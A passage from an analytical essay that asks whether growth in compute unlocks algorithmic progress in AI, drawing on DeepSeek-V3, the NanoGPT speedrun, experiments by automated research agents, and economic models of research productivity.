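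Mixture of experts has a similar history. The idea dates from the 1990s, and researchers had a practical version working with LSTMs before anyone applied it to Transformers. The first experiments with the Transformer, multi-query attention and this early mixture-of-experts model each used on the order of 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip, can do that in about seven hours at 40% of its peak speed. The versions that companies use today include refinements from later, larger experiments, but it's unclear how much of the gain comes from those refinements.

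These examples may make improvements look easier to find than they usually are. Tenfold gains are hard to miss, so researchers tend to find them early and in small runs. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and once in a while 10x. A 1.2x gain changes the loss so little that bad tuning can easily hide it.

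Josephson also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few developers run experiments at the frontier. Josephson replied that "small" now means something different. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small for a leading company but far beyond what most academics can run. A hundred H100s running for a week at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is roughly 600 times the total for all the models in the original Transformer paper combined, but only about one four-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. This is a good argument that leading companies have an advantage in research, but in making it Josephson gives up the idea that they need full-scale runs to find improvements.

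### How DeepSeek got to V3

Josephson's main practical example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek later turned into its reasoning models. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the 2022 American export rules. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. Josephson points out that DeepSeek trained its model on restricted hardware, and that its most important methods were compute-dependent.

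The table's upper estimate for mixture of experts is 11, the full ratio between the two runs, which assumes that this one method accounts for the whole difference. But DeepSeek also stored numbers with fewer bits and used multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model has to keep in memory, and the two companies trained on different text. The comparison is good evidence that better methods can replace a lot of hardware, but it is a poor measure of how much any one method contributed.

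DeepSeek tested its mixture-of-experts design in smaller models before training V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The first had 2 billion parameters and performed as well as a rival design that used 1.5 times as much computation in its experts. DeepSeek then trained a 16-billion-parameter version that matched Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 40% of the compute.

The published experiments for this design used about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP in total, and those for latent attention about 1.6 × 10²³. If the H800s ran at a third of their peak speed, V3's final run used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The experiments for each method therefore used around 4% or 5% as much compute as the run that benefited from it. Both sets of experiments took far more compute than the Transformer's inventors needed, though still well short of a full-scale run.

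### What published innovations cost

The experiment figures for DeepSeek come from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which lists 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute of all the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The measurable totals range from 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, for a way of computing attention with less memory, to almost 4 × 10²³ FLOP, for multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once.

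Nine of the 36 improvements needed negligible FLOP. Nearly all of these reorganize a calculation without changing its result, so their developers only had to run a few steps to check the speed. But some needed many chips. ZeRO splits the model's parameters and the optimizer's working data among the chips instead of giving each chip a full copy, and its developers used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. A later method for combining several kinds of parallel training used the equivalent of about 480. Problems of this kind hardly arise on a small cluster, so a developer without a large one has little chance to work on them, however many FLOP it can use.

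Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap at the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about half under a cap at the speed of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The list gives less support to that conclusion when broken down. Under a cap of 10²¹ FLOP, a little below GPT-2's training compute, 18 of the 36 innovations pass, but nine of those needed hardly any compute. Of the other 27, only nine pass. The innovations that pass are mostly older work. None of the eight from 2024 do, and seven of those eight used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP.

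Among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, reported FLOP grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more money as well as buying better chips. If reported FLOP kept growing at this rate, a typical innovation in this group would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

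But the fact that researchers use more compute does not show that they need more. Researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments, and total FLOP in the catalogue rises with the speed of the available hardware. A company with thousands of H100s has little reason to look for the smallest test that would settle a question. It may also run large demonstrations to convince other people of what its staff already believe.

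The experiments behind Chinchilla scaling used about 10²³ FLOP, but the mistake they corrected came from details of small runs. Someone who knew which details to correct could probably have found the right rule with much less compute. However, it took the larger study to show everyone that something was wrong.

The catalogue also leaves out a lot of compute. It covers only the first paper on each successful idea, so it misses failed attempts and most of the later work that confirmed an innovation at larger scale. It also misses all post-training and anything that closed companies kept secret. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would have used less compute. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform about 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts experiments, but would take a year to do so.

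Its biggest weakness here is that it counts every innovation equally. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in training efficiency up to 2023 to two changes, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. The Transformer took a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, well under the GPT-2 cap, but Chinchilla scaling exceeded the cap by a factor of 50 or more. The list includes mixture of experts only in DeepSeek's 2024 version, which also exceeded the cap, although the early LSTM version would have met it. The share of value found under a cap therefore depends heavily on whether one dates an advance by the first evidence that it works or by the version that companies adopted.

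### Ideas that pass the small test and fail the large one

Researchers at large companies describe a process of elimination. Jeff Dean of Google told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that it helps to test very large numbers of ideas at a thousandth of full scale, take the promising ones to medium scale, and then try the survivors in larger experiments. In the same interview, his colleague Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, said that the idea a brilliant researcher is most sure of has about a 2% chance of working. He also said that everyone seems to want to run their experiment at maximum scale, which he called "a human problem".

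Dean's figure was 100,000 ideas. If a thousandth of full scale means a thousandth of the compute, testing that many would use as much compute as a hundred full runs, so he probably meant the numbers loosely. But his general description fits Denain and Wu's budget estimates, in which final runs take a minority of the compute.

Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in a 2024 interview that changes that help small models can hurt large ones, and that nobody knows in advance whether a trend will hold. A laboratory that works only with small models might therefore spend a long time improving its methods and then find that they don't work on large ones. He thinks developers have to keep training large models partly to learn things they can't learn otherwise.

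This testimony is believable, but small tests can be informative even when many of the ideas that pass them fail at large scale. Suppose 20 of 1,000 ideas would help in a large model, roughly Shazeer's 2%, and that a small test passes 80% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. It would pass 16 good ideas and 98 bad ones, so about 86% of the ideas that looked promising would fail at large scale. But the small tests would also cut the number of large experiments from 1,000 to 114 and lose only four good ideas.

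Those four losses matter more for the unlocking model than the 98 failures. If a bad idea passes the small test, the developer wastes a larger test on it, but a good idea that fails is dropped. If the best improvements barely help small models, the small test might reject most of them. Laboratory researchers have often seen ideas fail after a good start, but they rarely find out that a rejected idea would have worked, because usually nobody keeps testing it.

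Some failures at large scale come from bugs rather than from the idea being tested. An unnamed practitioner, whose views appear in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, blamed early trouble with GPT-4's training on a rounding error. The developers were adding many small numbers in a low-precision format, in which a running total can get so large that adding another small number no longer changes it. The practitioner expected new failures of this sort at each level of scale and urged care when combining improvements, because each may bring its own subtle bug. Shazeer called the largest runs N = 1 experiments, meaning that the staff have to work out from a single case why something did or didn't work. More compute helps with these problems, but they arise in confirming and combining ideas that somebody has already had.

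### Predicting a large gain from small runs

A method that loses in a small run can still show promise if researchers test it at several sizes. Suppose its gain is 0.8x at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 1x at 10¹⁹ and 1.25x at 10²⁰. Researchers who tried only the smallest size would drop it, but those who tried all three would see the gain rise by a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. If the trend continued, the gain would be nearly 5x at 10²⁶. If the first and last measurements could each be off by 10%, the prediction could be anywhere from about 2x to 10x. That range is too wide for planning a budget but good enough to justify a bigger test. Even 10% accuracy is hard to achieve, because if the loss above its floor falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, a 10% error in the gain corresponds to an error of only half a percent in that loss.

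Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, think such predictions have a bad reputation mainly because people tune small models too little. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. With 4 random combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one.

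Small models were much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. For a 95% chance of hitting at least one such combination, a researcher would need about 37 tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. But one run at the larger size takes as much compute as 1,024 at the smaller, so the 10 larger runs would take almost 300 times as much compute as the 37 smaller ones.

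This weakens Tillman's argument that compute can make up for a rough first attempt at a good idea. A rough version may look bad in a small model, and its flaws may matter less in a larger one. But more tuning of the small model would also show that the idea is good, with a small fraction of the compute. Somebody has to do that for every idea that might be worth tuning, though, and most researchers try far fewer than 256 combinations.

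As a test case, Lourie and colleagues took the old question of where to put the normalization layers in a Transformer. The original design put them after each block, and the field took nearly three years to settle on putting them before. As late as 2019, a study found the original placement better for translation with plenty of data. Lourie and colleagues found that the newer placement was easier to tune and scaled better over the range they tested. Their 1,535 runs, at three sizes, together used about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model.

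Beyond that range, the older design appeared to win eventually when they let each design have its own loss floor, but the newer one stayed ahead when they gave both the same floor. Small runs give very poor estimates of the floor, which decides the result of a long extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against simply choosing the design with the lowest predicted loss. They knew the accepted answer before they started, so the exercise is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new method would be.

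Other predictions have had mixed success. *ArchSpace* (2026) used a scaling law to predict the best learning rate for a billion-parameter model trained on 150 billion tokens, but the best rate it found was about 3.6 times higher than predicted. Runs with lower rates were ahead for much of training, and the higher rate did better only after the final phase, in which the learning rate falls. A researcher who stopped those runs early to save compute would have chosen a rate that was too low.

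For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues made most of their first comparisons in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then used the best choices in runs of 16,000. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. Such a forecast lets a developer abandon a bad recipe halfway, but it covers only the rest of a run with the same model, so it doesn't show what a bigger model would gain. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that small runs in two game environments predicted performance and the best settings for jobs up to 100 times larger. The predictions were much more reliable for Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, than for average reward. In one of the games, though, the best model size did not change steadily with compute.

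### Which parts of a larger pool are within reach

Small experiments can probably find changes to architectures and optimizers whose gains vary smoothly with compute, if researchers tune them well and test several sizes. These changes include the Transformer and mixture of experts, so they account for a good deal of the value in past progress. For improvements of this kind, growth in compute can make the pool of improvements more valuable while still leaving small laboratories able to find the new ones.

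Changes to training data are harder to judge. Models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities if they were trained on the same text, but this doesn't hold when the text differs. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their method to research that doesn't change the data. Mohri and colleagues used small models to predict that raw web text would overtake filtered text near 10³⁰ FLOP, but nobody will be able to check that soon.

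Small experiments are least useful for abilities that small models don't have. *Signal and Noise* (2025) cites research on benchmarks where only models trained with a lot of compute score better than chance. A small model scores at chance with or without a useful change, so its score doesn't show whether the change is useful. Partial credit or an easier version of the task sometimes helps, but researchers have to know which ability they are looking for.

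RLVR is the clearest case of small experiments misleading researchers about a very valuable method. After failures like DeepSeek's early ones with small models, a company that could train nothing larger might reasonably have given up. The groups that later got the method working with 7 billion parameters had good reason to keep trying, because they had already seen it succeed in a much larger model.

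## How much progress comes from research at a fixed training budget?

One test of the unlocking model is to measure how quickly research improves algorithms when training runs stay the same size. If progress is as fast there as at the compute frontier, growth in compute isn't needed to explain it. The best evidence comes from very small models, which have become roughly 1.6x more efficient each year. For the field as a whole, Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8x a year. On a logarithmic scale, the efficiency of small models has therefore improved at a little over 40% of the overall pace.

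Some of these studies fix the training budget and measure how good the models become. The others fix model quality and measure how much less compute is needed to reach it, so their training runs shrink.

### Old and new recipes at the same budget

In September 2026, two researchers published a direct comparison of model recipes and training text from 2019 to 2025. They chose one published recipe and one public text collection for each year, then trained models from scratch on different combinations of recipe and text, with budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. Because the training text differed, the researchers compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks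 instead of their loss.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest gave a 12.0x gain, and switching from the oldest model recipe to the newest gave 3.7x. Both changes together gave 1.57x a year, which compounds to about 15x over six years. That is about a third of the 44x you get by multiplying the two separate gains. The researchers describe the gains as mostly independent because adding separate effects for the recipe and the text explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. However, effects on benchmark scores can be additive even when the compute savings don't multiply.

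The researchers expect the true uncertainty to be larger than their error bars, mainly because they tuned little besides the learning rate. The 12.0x figure also partly reflects how well newer datasets suit the benchmark's general multiple-choice questions. The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with those questions. The experiment left out synthetic data, text written by experts and reinforcement learning.

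The researchers think model research mattered mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. As models, texts and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become impossibly slow, and many of the best-known changes to models allow more growth before this happens. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP can't show the value of preventing a failure that happens only at 10²⁵. The data figure may instead be too high for larger runs, since strict filtering helps less as models grow. The split between data and models could therefore be very different at the frontier.

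### A contest with a fixed target

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips, to a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web pages, FineWeb. Contestants start from a model with 124 million parameters and may change almost anything except the text. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the early records. The later ones come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, *Aster* (2026), the AI evaluator METR (2026), and Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026).

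| Date | Training time | Speed relative to start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1x |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | 1.4x |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8x |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | 9x |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | 15x |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19x |
| Early 2026 | 95.2 seconds | 28x |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31x |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | 35x |

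In the first eight months, the record time halved about every two months. Over the next 17 months it fell by a factor of 2.3, or one halving about every 14 months. Progress was also uneven, with the record staying near three minutes until July 2025 and then falling 20% in three months.

Individual improvements shrank even more. The 18 improvements between the 1st and 19th records cut the time by about 14% each on average, and five of them cut it by more than 20%. The next 63 averaged about 1.3%, and none exceeded 8%. Contestants kept the time falling by submitting many more small improvements.

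### The cost of another 1%

Later records may have brought smaller speed-ups because contestants submitted smaller pieces of work, not because research became harder. METR (2026) estimated that until about the 19th record, a 1% speed-up cost around $200 in labour, or a little over an hour at $150 an hour. After that, it cost about $2,500, or 16 hours. But within the later period, the cost of a 1% speed-up stayed roughly constant while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

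METR describes this with a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

Here A is training speed, R is research effort and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If β were 1, doubling the speed would double the effort needed for the next 1% gain in speed. Because the effort needed for each such gain hardly changed over one doubling of speed, METR estimates that β was about zero, though it doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

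The evidence for such a flat trend is weak. Two contributors told METR that they had spent 142 hours on six records, which together cut the time by 9.8%. For the other records, METR had an AI model estimate the hours from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates matched the contributors' own poorly. For one record, it estimated about 7 hours when the contributor remembered 40. Errors that large could easily hide a gradual rise in effort.

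The figure of 16 hours also leaves out time spent thinking and talking about ideas, which one contributor estimated at a further 500 hours over the year. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average time the two reported for a specific record. Neither contributor felt that improvements had become quicker to find. Their tools and intuition had improved, but the remaining ideas had become scarcer. A constant number of hours per record could therefore mean that growing skill was making up for the scarcity of ideas.

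The much larger jump in labour per 1% speedup around the 19th record has a clearer cause. In the early months, contestants were mostly working through a backlog of published research, and further gains took more labour once they had used up most of it. METR classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by 6.7x, ideas adapted from earlier work by 3.0x, and ideas invented in the contest by 1.6x. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones, and inventions took about eight times as much labour per 1% speedup as ideas taken directly from papers or libraries.

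### Fewer operations or faster chips

Contestants can save time by using fewer operations or by getting the chips to perform them faster. By early 2025, they had cut training time from 45 minutes to 3, a 15-fold speedup, and training text from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. Model size changed little, so the number of operations fell by a factor of about 14, and faster processing contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The split between the two was similar through early 2026.

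Some individual systems improvements were much larger than this suggests. Spreading the Muon optimizer's calculations across the chips, upgrading the PyTorch software library and storing some numbers with fewer bits together made training 1.3x faster. Other changes had presumably made each token slower to process, and the systems work recovered that time. The starting code was also well optimized, so there was less to gain than in 2019.

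METR cites two comparisons with the original GPT-2. Parker Whitfill estimated that training on the same hardware had become 707x faster, including the effect of better software, while Hans Gundlach estimated that the cost had fallen about 75x. Their totals differ, but both found that FLOP efficiency improved by 1.6x to 1.7x a year. Gundlach and colleagues could explain at most a factor of 100 over 11 years at small scale, which implies a similar pace of about 1.5x a year.

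Progress in the speedrun is much faster than the 1.24x a year from newer model recipes in the September 2026 experiment. Speedrun contestants tune every detail to one model size and one target, so some of their gains probably wouldn't carry over to other models, whereas a published recipe has to be useful more widely.

A scaling test in 2024 suggests that many of the contest's early methods also work at larger scale. Jordan applied the October 2024 recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the original size. The model matched GPT-2's performance on one benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for a baseline by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. That was a 2.5x saving, down from about 3.5x at the original size. Jordan expects some of the contest's methods to fail at larger scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as limiting how large its output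 values can get.

### The falling price of GPT-2

OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests for about $73 with his own project, nanochat, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5x a year.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how the total might break down:

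| Source of saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x |
| Optimizations for particular hardware | 2.5x |
| Better data | 8x |

Without cheaper hardware, the saving is 100x, or 1.9x a year. Byrnes chose these factors, rather than measuring them, to see whether his account of progress could plausibly reach 600x. Even so, his 5x for learning algorithms works out at 1.26x a year, almost exactly the pace the September 2026 experiment later measured for model recipes. In both comparisons, better data also accounts for more of the gain than better algorithms do. Nanochat trains on educational web pages and is tested on knowledge and reasoning, so its training data suits its tests unusually well.

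Byrnes thinks the history of language models weakly supports the view that people quickly approach the best efficiency possible for a given task, with the data and hardware they have, rather than continuing to find large gains over thousands of person-years of work. The speedrun counts somewhat against this view. Contestants had already applied a dozen well-known techniques by mid-2025, yet the training time has since fallen by another factor of 2.3. That is still modest next to the 15x reduction that came before it.

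### What automated searches find

AI agents can now do this kind of research, which makes it easier to count how many experiments each improvement takes. The agents have improved quickly. In mid-2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) found that agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun records even with detailed explanations of the code changes. By early 2026, the official history listed four new records credited jointly to an AI agent and a person.

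Karpathy's autoresearch project lets an agent edit a small model's training code, run it for up to five minutes and keep the change if the result improves. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in one two-day session and found 20 improvements. If each experiment used one GPU, they would have taken at most about 58 GPU-hours in total, or about three per improvement. Together, the 20 changes sped up a larger model's training by 11%.

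A chart reproduced by Garry's List shows a shorter series with 15 improvements from 83 experiments, or about one in six, compared with one in 35 in the longer session. The difference is consistent with easy improvements running out, but the two series may have started from different code. Most of the changes in the chart adjusted settings such as the learning rate, the batch size or how much earlier text attention can reach. Such changes may suit only one model size, so the nanochat leaderboard accepts only changes that should work across models of different depths.

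Searches for new architectures can also produce many successes. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute on long texts. It reports 105 designs that beat the best existing ones, or one for every 17 experiments, but these designs may contain far fewer than 105 separate ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies the most successful attempts, cut a training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes in ten rounds. The models often proposed useful ideas but tended to stop producing better ones early on.

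Searches for better optimizers give the most detailed evidence of a slowdown. One track of the speedrun fixes the architecture and counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that worked on this track for two weeks. They did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 H200 hours, and reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. However, they relied on methods recently published by people. In a separate session, the agents could test only ideas that passed a novelty check, and they found no improvement.

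Prime Intellect repeated the exercise in August with 18 models and no internet access (*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*). The agents started from 3,290 steps, and human contestants had by then claimed 2,600. The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 3,010 steps on its first day but needed almost eight more days to reach 2,726. If its eight H200s were busy throughout, each 1% reduction took about 22 GPU-hours on the first day and 150 afterwards. The second-best model, Opus 5, also slowed down, saving 245 steps on the first day and 125 over the next two days.

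But Opus 5 reached 2,920 steps in less than three days, using at most about 560 GPU-hours. That is slightly better than the May result, with about a twenty-fifth of the compute. The comparison overstates the newer model's advantage, because that model started from a better-tuned baseline and may have seen some of the relevant methods in its training data. The May total also included the unsuccessful search for novel ideas. Still, the differences between models in August show that research skill matters a great deal when experiment compute is fixed. Most agents found similar ideas, but the better ones measured random variation more carefully, retested weak results and went back to rejected ideas after other parts of the recipe had changed.

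Agents found much less when they started from a record that people had already heavily optimized. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each for AI use and GPU time to improve the speedrun's 78th record. In METR's retests, Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have gained about 4%. For the newer models, progress was roughly proportional to the logarithm of spending, so each further 1% cost more. The apparent gains of the two oldest models were random variation. The contest's maintainer would have accepted most of the newer models' ideas but thought they were less useful for training other models, because the agents were "mostly fiddling with knobs".

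But improvements can remain after a search stalls. Dozens of people and hundreds of agents had already worked on Karpathy's autoresearch task when Recursive, a company building automated research systems, tried it. Its system found a solution that trained to the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run 1.3 times as fast as the best earlier solution. One of the largest gains came from a better way for the network to use the last few words of its input, which is more than a change of settings.

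### Help from larger models

These contests fix their training budgets, but contestants draw on research by people whose budgets are growing. The speedrun's early contestants took two of their methods from Google's Gemma 2, and a later one combined an older idea with work by DeepSeek. They also used software libraries that developers had improved for much larger projects. If compute had stopped growing everywhere, contestants might have had fewer ideas to borrow. It is hard to say how many fewer, because many ideas used in large models first worked in small ones.

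Muon began in the speedrun and later helped to train frontier-scale models, so research at a fixed small scale can find improvements that matter at the frontier. But the speedrun rewards any trick that helps a 124-million-parameter model reach one particular loss, and it can't reward a method that helps only larger models. METR also warns that pretraining a small model is only one part of AI research.

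For the same reason, the gap between 1.6x a year in small models and 2.8x overall doesn't measure what growth in compute contributes. Part of the gap probably comes from old improvements, such as the Transformer, gaining value as training runs grow. Some may come from longer texts and other changes that the small experiments don't measure, and some may be error in the overall estimate.

The slowdown in the speedrun doesn't settle the question either, because the fixed-pool model and the unlocking model both predict that research at one scale will run short of easy improvements. They differ in what they predict at larger scales. If more compute unlocks new improvements, a speedrun with a hundred times the compute should have its own early burst of progress, even if contestants start with the best small-scale recipe. Prime Intellect calls larger speedruns a promising but compute-intensive direction.

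## Do other fields run out of ideas or gain new ones?

In many fields, steady progress has required more and more researchers. Research can get harder even while the number of possible improvements grows, so this doesn't show that fewer ideas are left. The closest parallel to AI is classical algorithms, such as those for sorting a list or multiplying matrices. Better algorithms are often far more valuable on larger problems, but improvements have become rarer since the 1970s, even though computers have become vastly faster.

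### Drawing from a fixed pool

In the simplest theory, researchers draw ideas one at a time from a fixed distribution, and only the best idea found so far matters. The tenth idea has a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far, because any of the ten is equally likely to be the best. The thousandth has a one-in-a-thousand chance. On average, 100 tests produce about five records (counting the first idea), and 10,000 produce about ten. Finding records at a steady rate therefore takes an exponentially growing number of tests, whatever the distribution.

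In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Samuel Kortum used this process to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In his model, a patent is a new record. Records get harder to set as techniques improve, so a constant flow of patents needs a growing number of researchers.

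The size of each record depends on how common very good ideas are. Kortum needed a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea is better than x falls as x^(−s). The quality of the best of K ideas then grows in proportion to K^(1/s). If s is 5, ten times as many tests make the best idea about 1.6 times as good, and if the total number of tests grows by 10% a year, productivity grows by about 2% a year. Under an exponential distribution, where extremely good ideas are much rarer, each tenfold increase in tests adds the same fixed amount, so percentage growth falls toward zero.

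Kortum assumed that the pool was fixed and did not try to show that it was. In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), he wrote that discoveries might create general knowledge that improves the distribution of undiscovered techniques, but he left this out to keep the model simple.

### Combining old ideas

New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. A field that can test 45 pairs a year would need one year to test every pair from ten ideas and 110 years to test every pair from a hundred.

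*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models economic growth as the result of combining existing ideas into new ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. It concludes that possible ideas are abundant, so the capacity to turn them into usable ones ultimately limits growth. In AI, that capacity includes researchers' time and compute for experiments. If these are the bottleneck, adding more possible ideas does little to speed up progress unless the new ideas are better or easier to find.

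*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) combines this idea with Kortum's. A recipe may include or leave out each of N ingredients, which gives 2^N possible recipes, or about a million with 20 ingredients and a trillion with 40. If the quality of each recipe is an independent draw from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the best recipe has a quality of about 14 with 20 ingredients and 28 with 40. Doubling the ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe, so steady percentage growth no longer requires a Pareto distribution. But the number of ingredients must still grow exponentially, which in the model takes a growing number of researchers.

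The model's assumption about testing is optimistic, because researchers who go from 20 ingredients to 40 have to learn the quality of a trillion recipes, most of which may be useless. Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, who asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". The model also assumes that the quality of each recipe is an independent draw, which is doubtful for AI because a combination usually contains components that researchers have already tested.

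In Kortum's model, steady growth needs only a constant number of valuable ideas each year, because each one brings a percentage improvement. In Jones's, each new idea brings a proportionally smaller improvement, so steady growth needs more ideas each year. Jones reports that patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all increased substantially, which supports his model. But the result depends on what one counts. Kortum found no trend because he counted only domestic patents, and he noted that including foreign patents would have shown a clear increase.

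The NanoGPT speedrun looks more like Jones's version, since its later records were more numerous but much smaller. That pattern is weak evidence that the number of combinations is growing, because improvements would also shrink if the pool of ideas were fixed and few of them were extremely good. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the phrase "the adjacent possible" for whatever is one step away from what already exists. This idea, too, can be tested only with a model of how many useful steps each discovery adds.

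### Ideas from outside the field

A field can also gain ideas from elsewhere. Suppose it has 100 available improvements and researchers find a tenth of those remaining each year. Without new ones, they find ten in the first year, nine in the second and about four in the tenth. If ten new improvements become available every year, they can find ten a year indefinitely. If new improvements stop becoming available, the number found each year halves in less than seven years.

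*On the Sources and Significance of Interindustry Differences in Technological Opportunities* (Klevorick et al., 1995) describes three possible sources of new ideas for a field: new science and scientific techniques, technology developed in other industries or institutions, and the field's own earlier advances. It uses a survey of industrial research to compare how much each source matters in different industries. A later paper, *A search theoretic model of productivity, science and innovation*, applies the same thinking to search models. It argues that drawing on science adds novel ideas to the distribution that firms search, which makes productivity improvements more likely.

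The unlocking model of AI progress is a version of this theory in which the inflow comes largely from the chip industry. If it is right, AI research would slow some time after growth in compute stopped, as researchers used up the improvements already within reach. The delay would depend on how many of those improvements were left and how fast researchers worked through them. Other inflows, such as new mathematics or ideas from neuroscience, could continue without larger training runs.

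### More researchers for the same growth

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If ten researchers once produced 2% growth a year and it now takes twenty, research productivity has halved. One of the main examples in the economics paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the long-running trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. For the American economy as a whole, the paper found that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

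Chip research looks worse on this measure than research in the rest of the economy, but it produced far more for each increase in effort. The number of researchers grew 18-fold while the number of transistors on a chip grew about a millionfold, so each doubling of the transistor count increased the effort needed for the next by only about 15%. By comparison, an economy that grows by 2% a year takes 35 years to double its output, and if research effort doubles every 13 years, it grows more than sixfold in that time. Research productivity fell quickly in chips partly because chips improved so quickly.

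By the same calculation, β in METR's formula is about 0.2 for chips and about 2.7 for the economy in this example. METR's rough estimate for the later speedrun is zero.

### How the pool can grow while research gets harder

None of these figures shows whether the pool of ideas was shrinking. Suppose a field has 100 available improvements, and a researcher has a 1% chance of finding any given one in a year, so each researcher finds one a year on average. A decade later, 200 improvements are available, but they are subtler, and the chance of finding any given one is 0.25%. Each researcher now finds one every two years on average. The field needs twice as many researchers to find improvements at the same rate, even though the pool has doubled.

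In Jones's model, too, the number of possible recipes grows very rapidly, yet steady growth still requires more and more researchers. Conversely, better tools can keep research productivity constant while the pool of ideas shrinks, as may have happened in the later speedrun.

The pool might also grow because new fields replace old ones. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues consider whether research productivity could fall within every narrow field but not in the economy as a whole. Someone studying mechanical gears or vacuum tubes would have found diminishing returns and missed the transistor. Tillman's many pools of improvements follow the same pattern. Bloom and colleagues answer that research productivity has fallen for the whole economy too, so new fields have not fully made up for the decline in old ones.

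Chip designers had ever better computers and instruments, but they still needed 18 times as many people. If better tools opened new improvements for them, the effect was too small to offset the rising difficulty.

### Ideas or growth?

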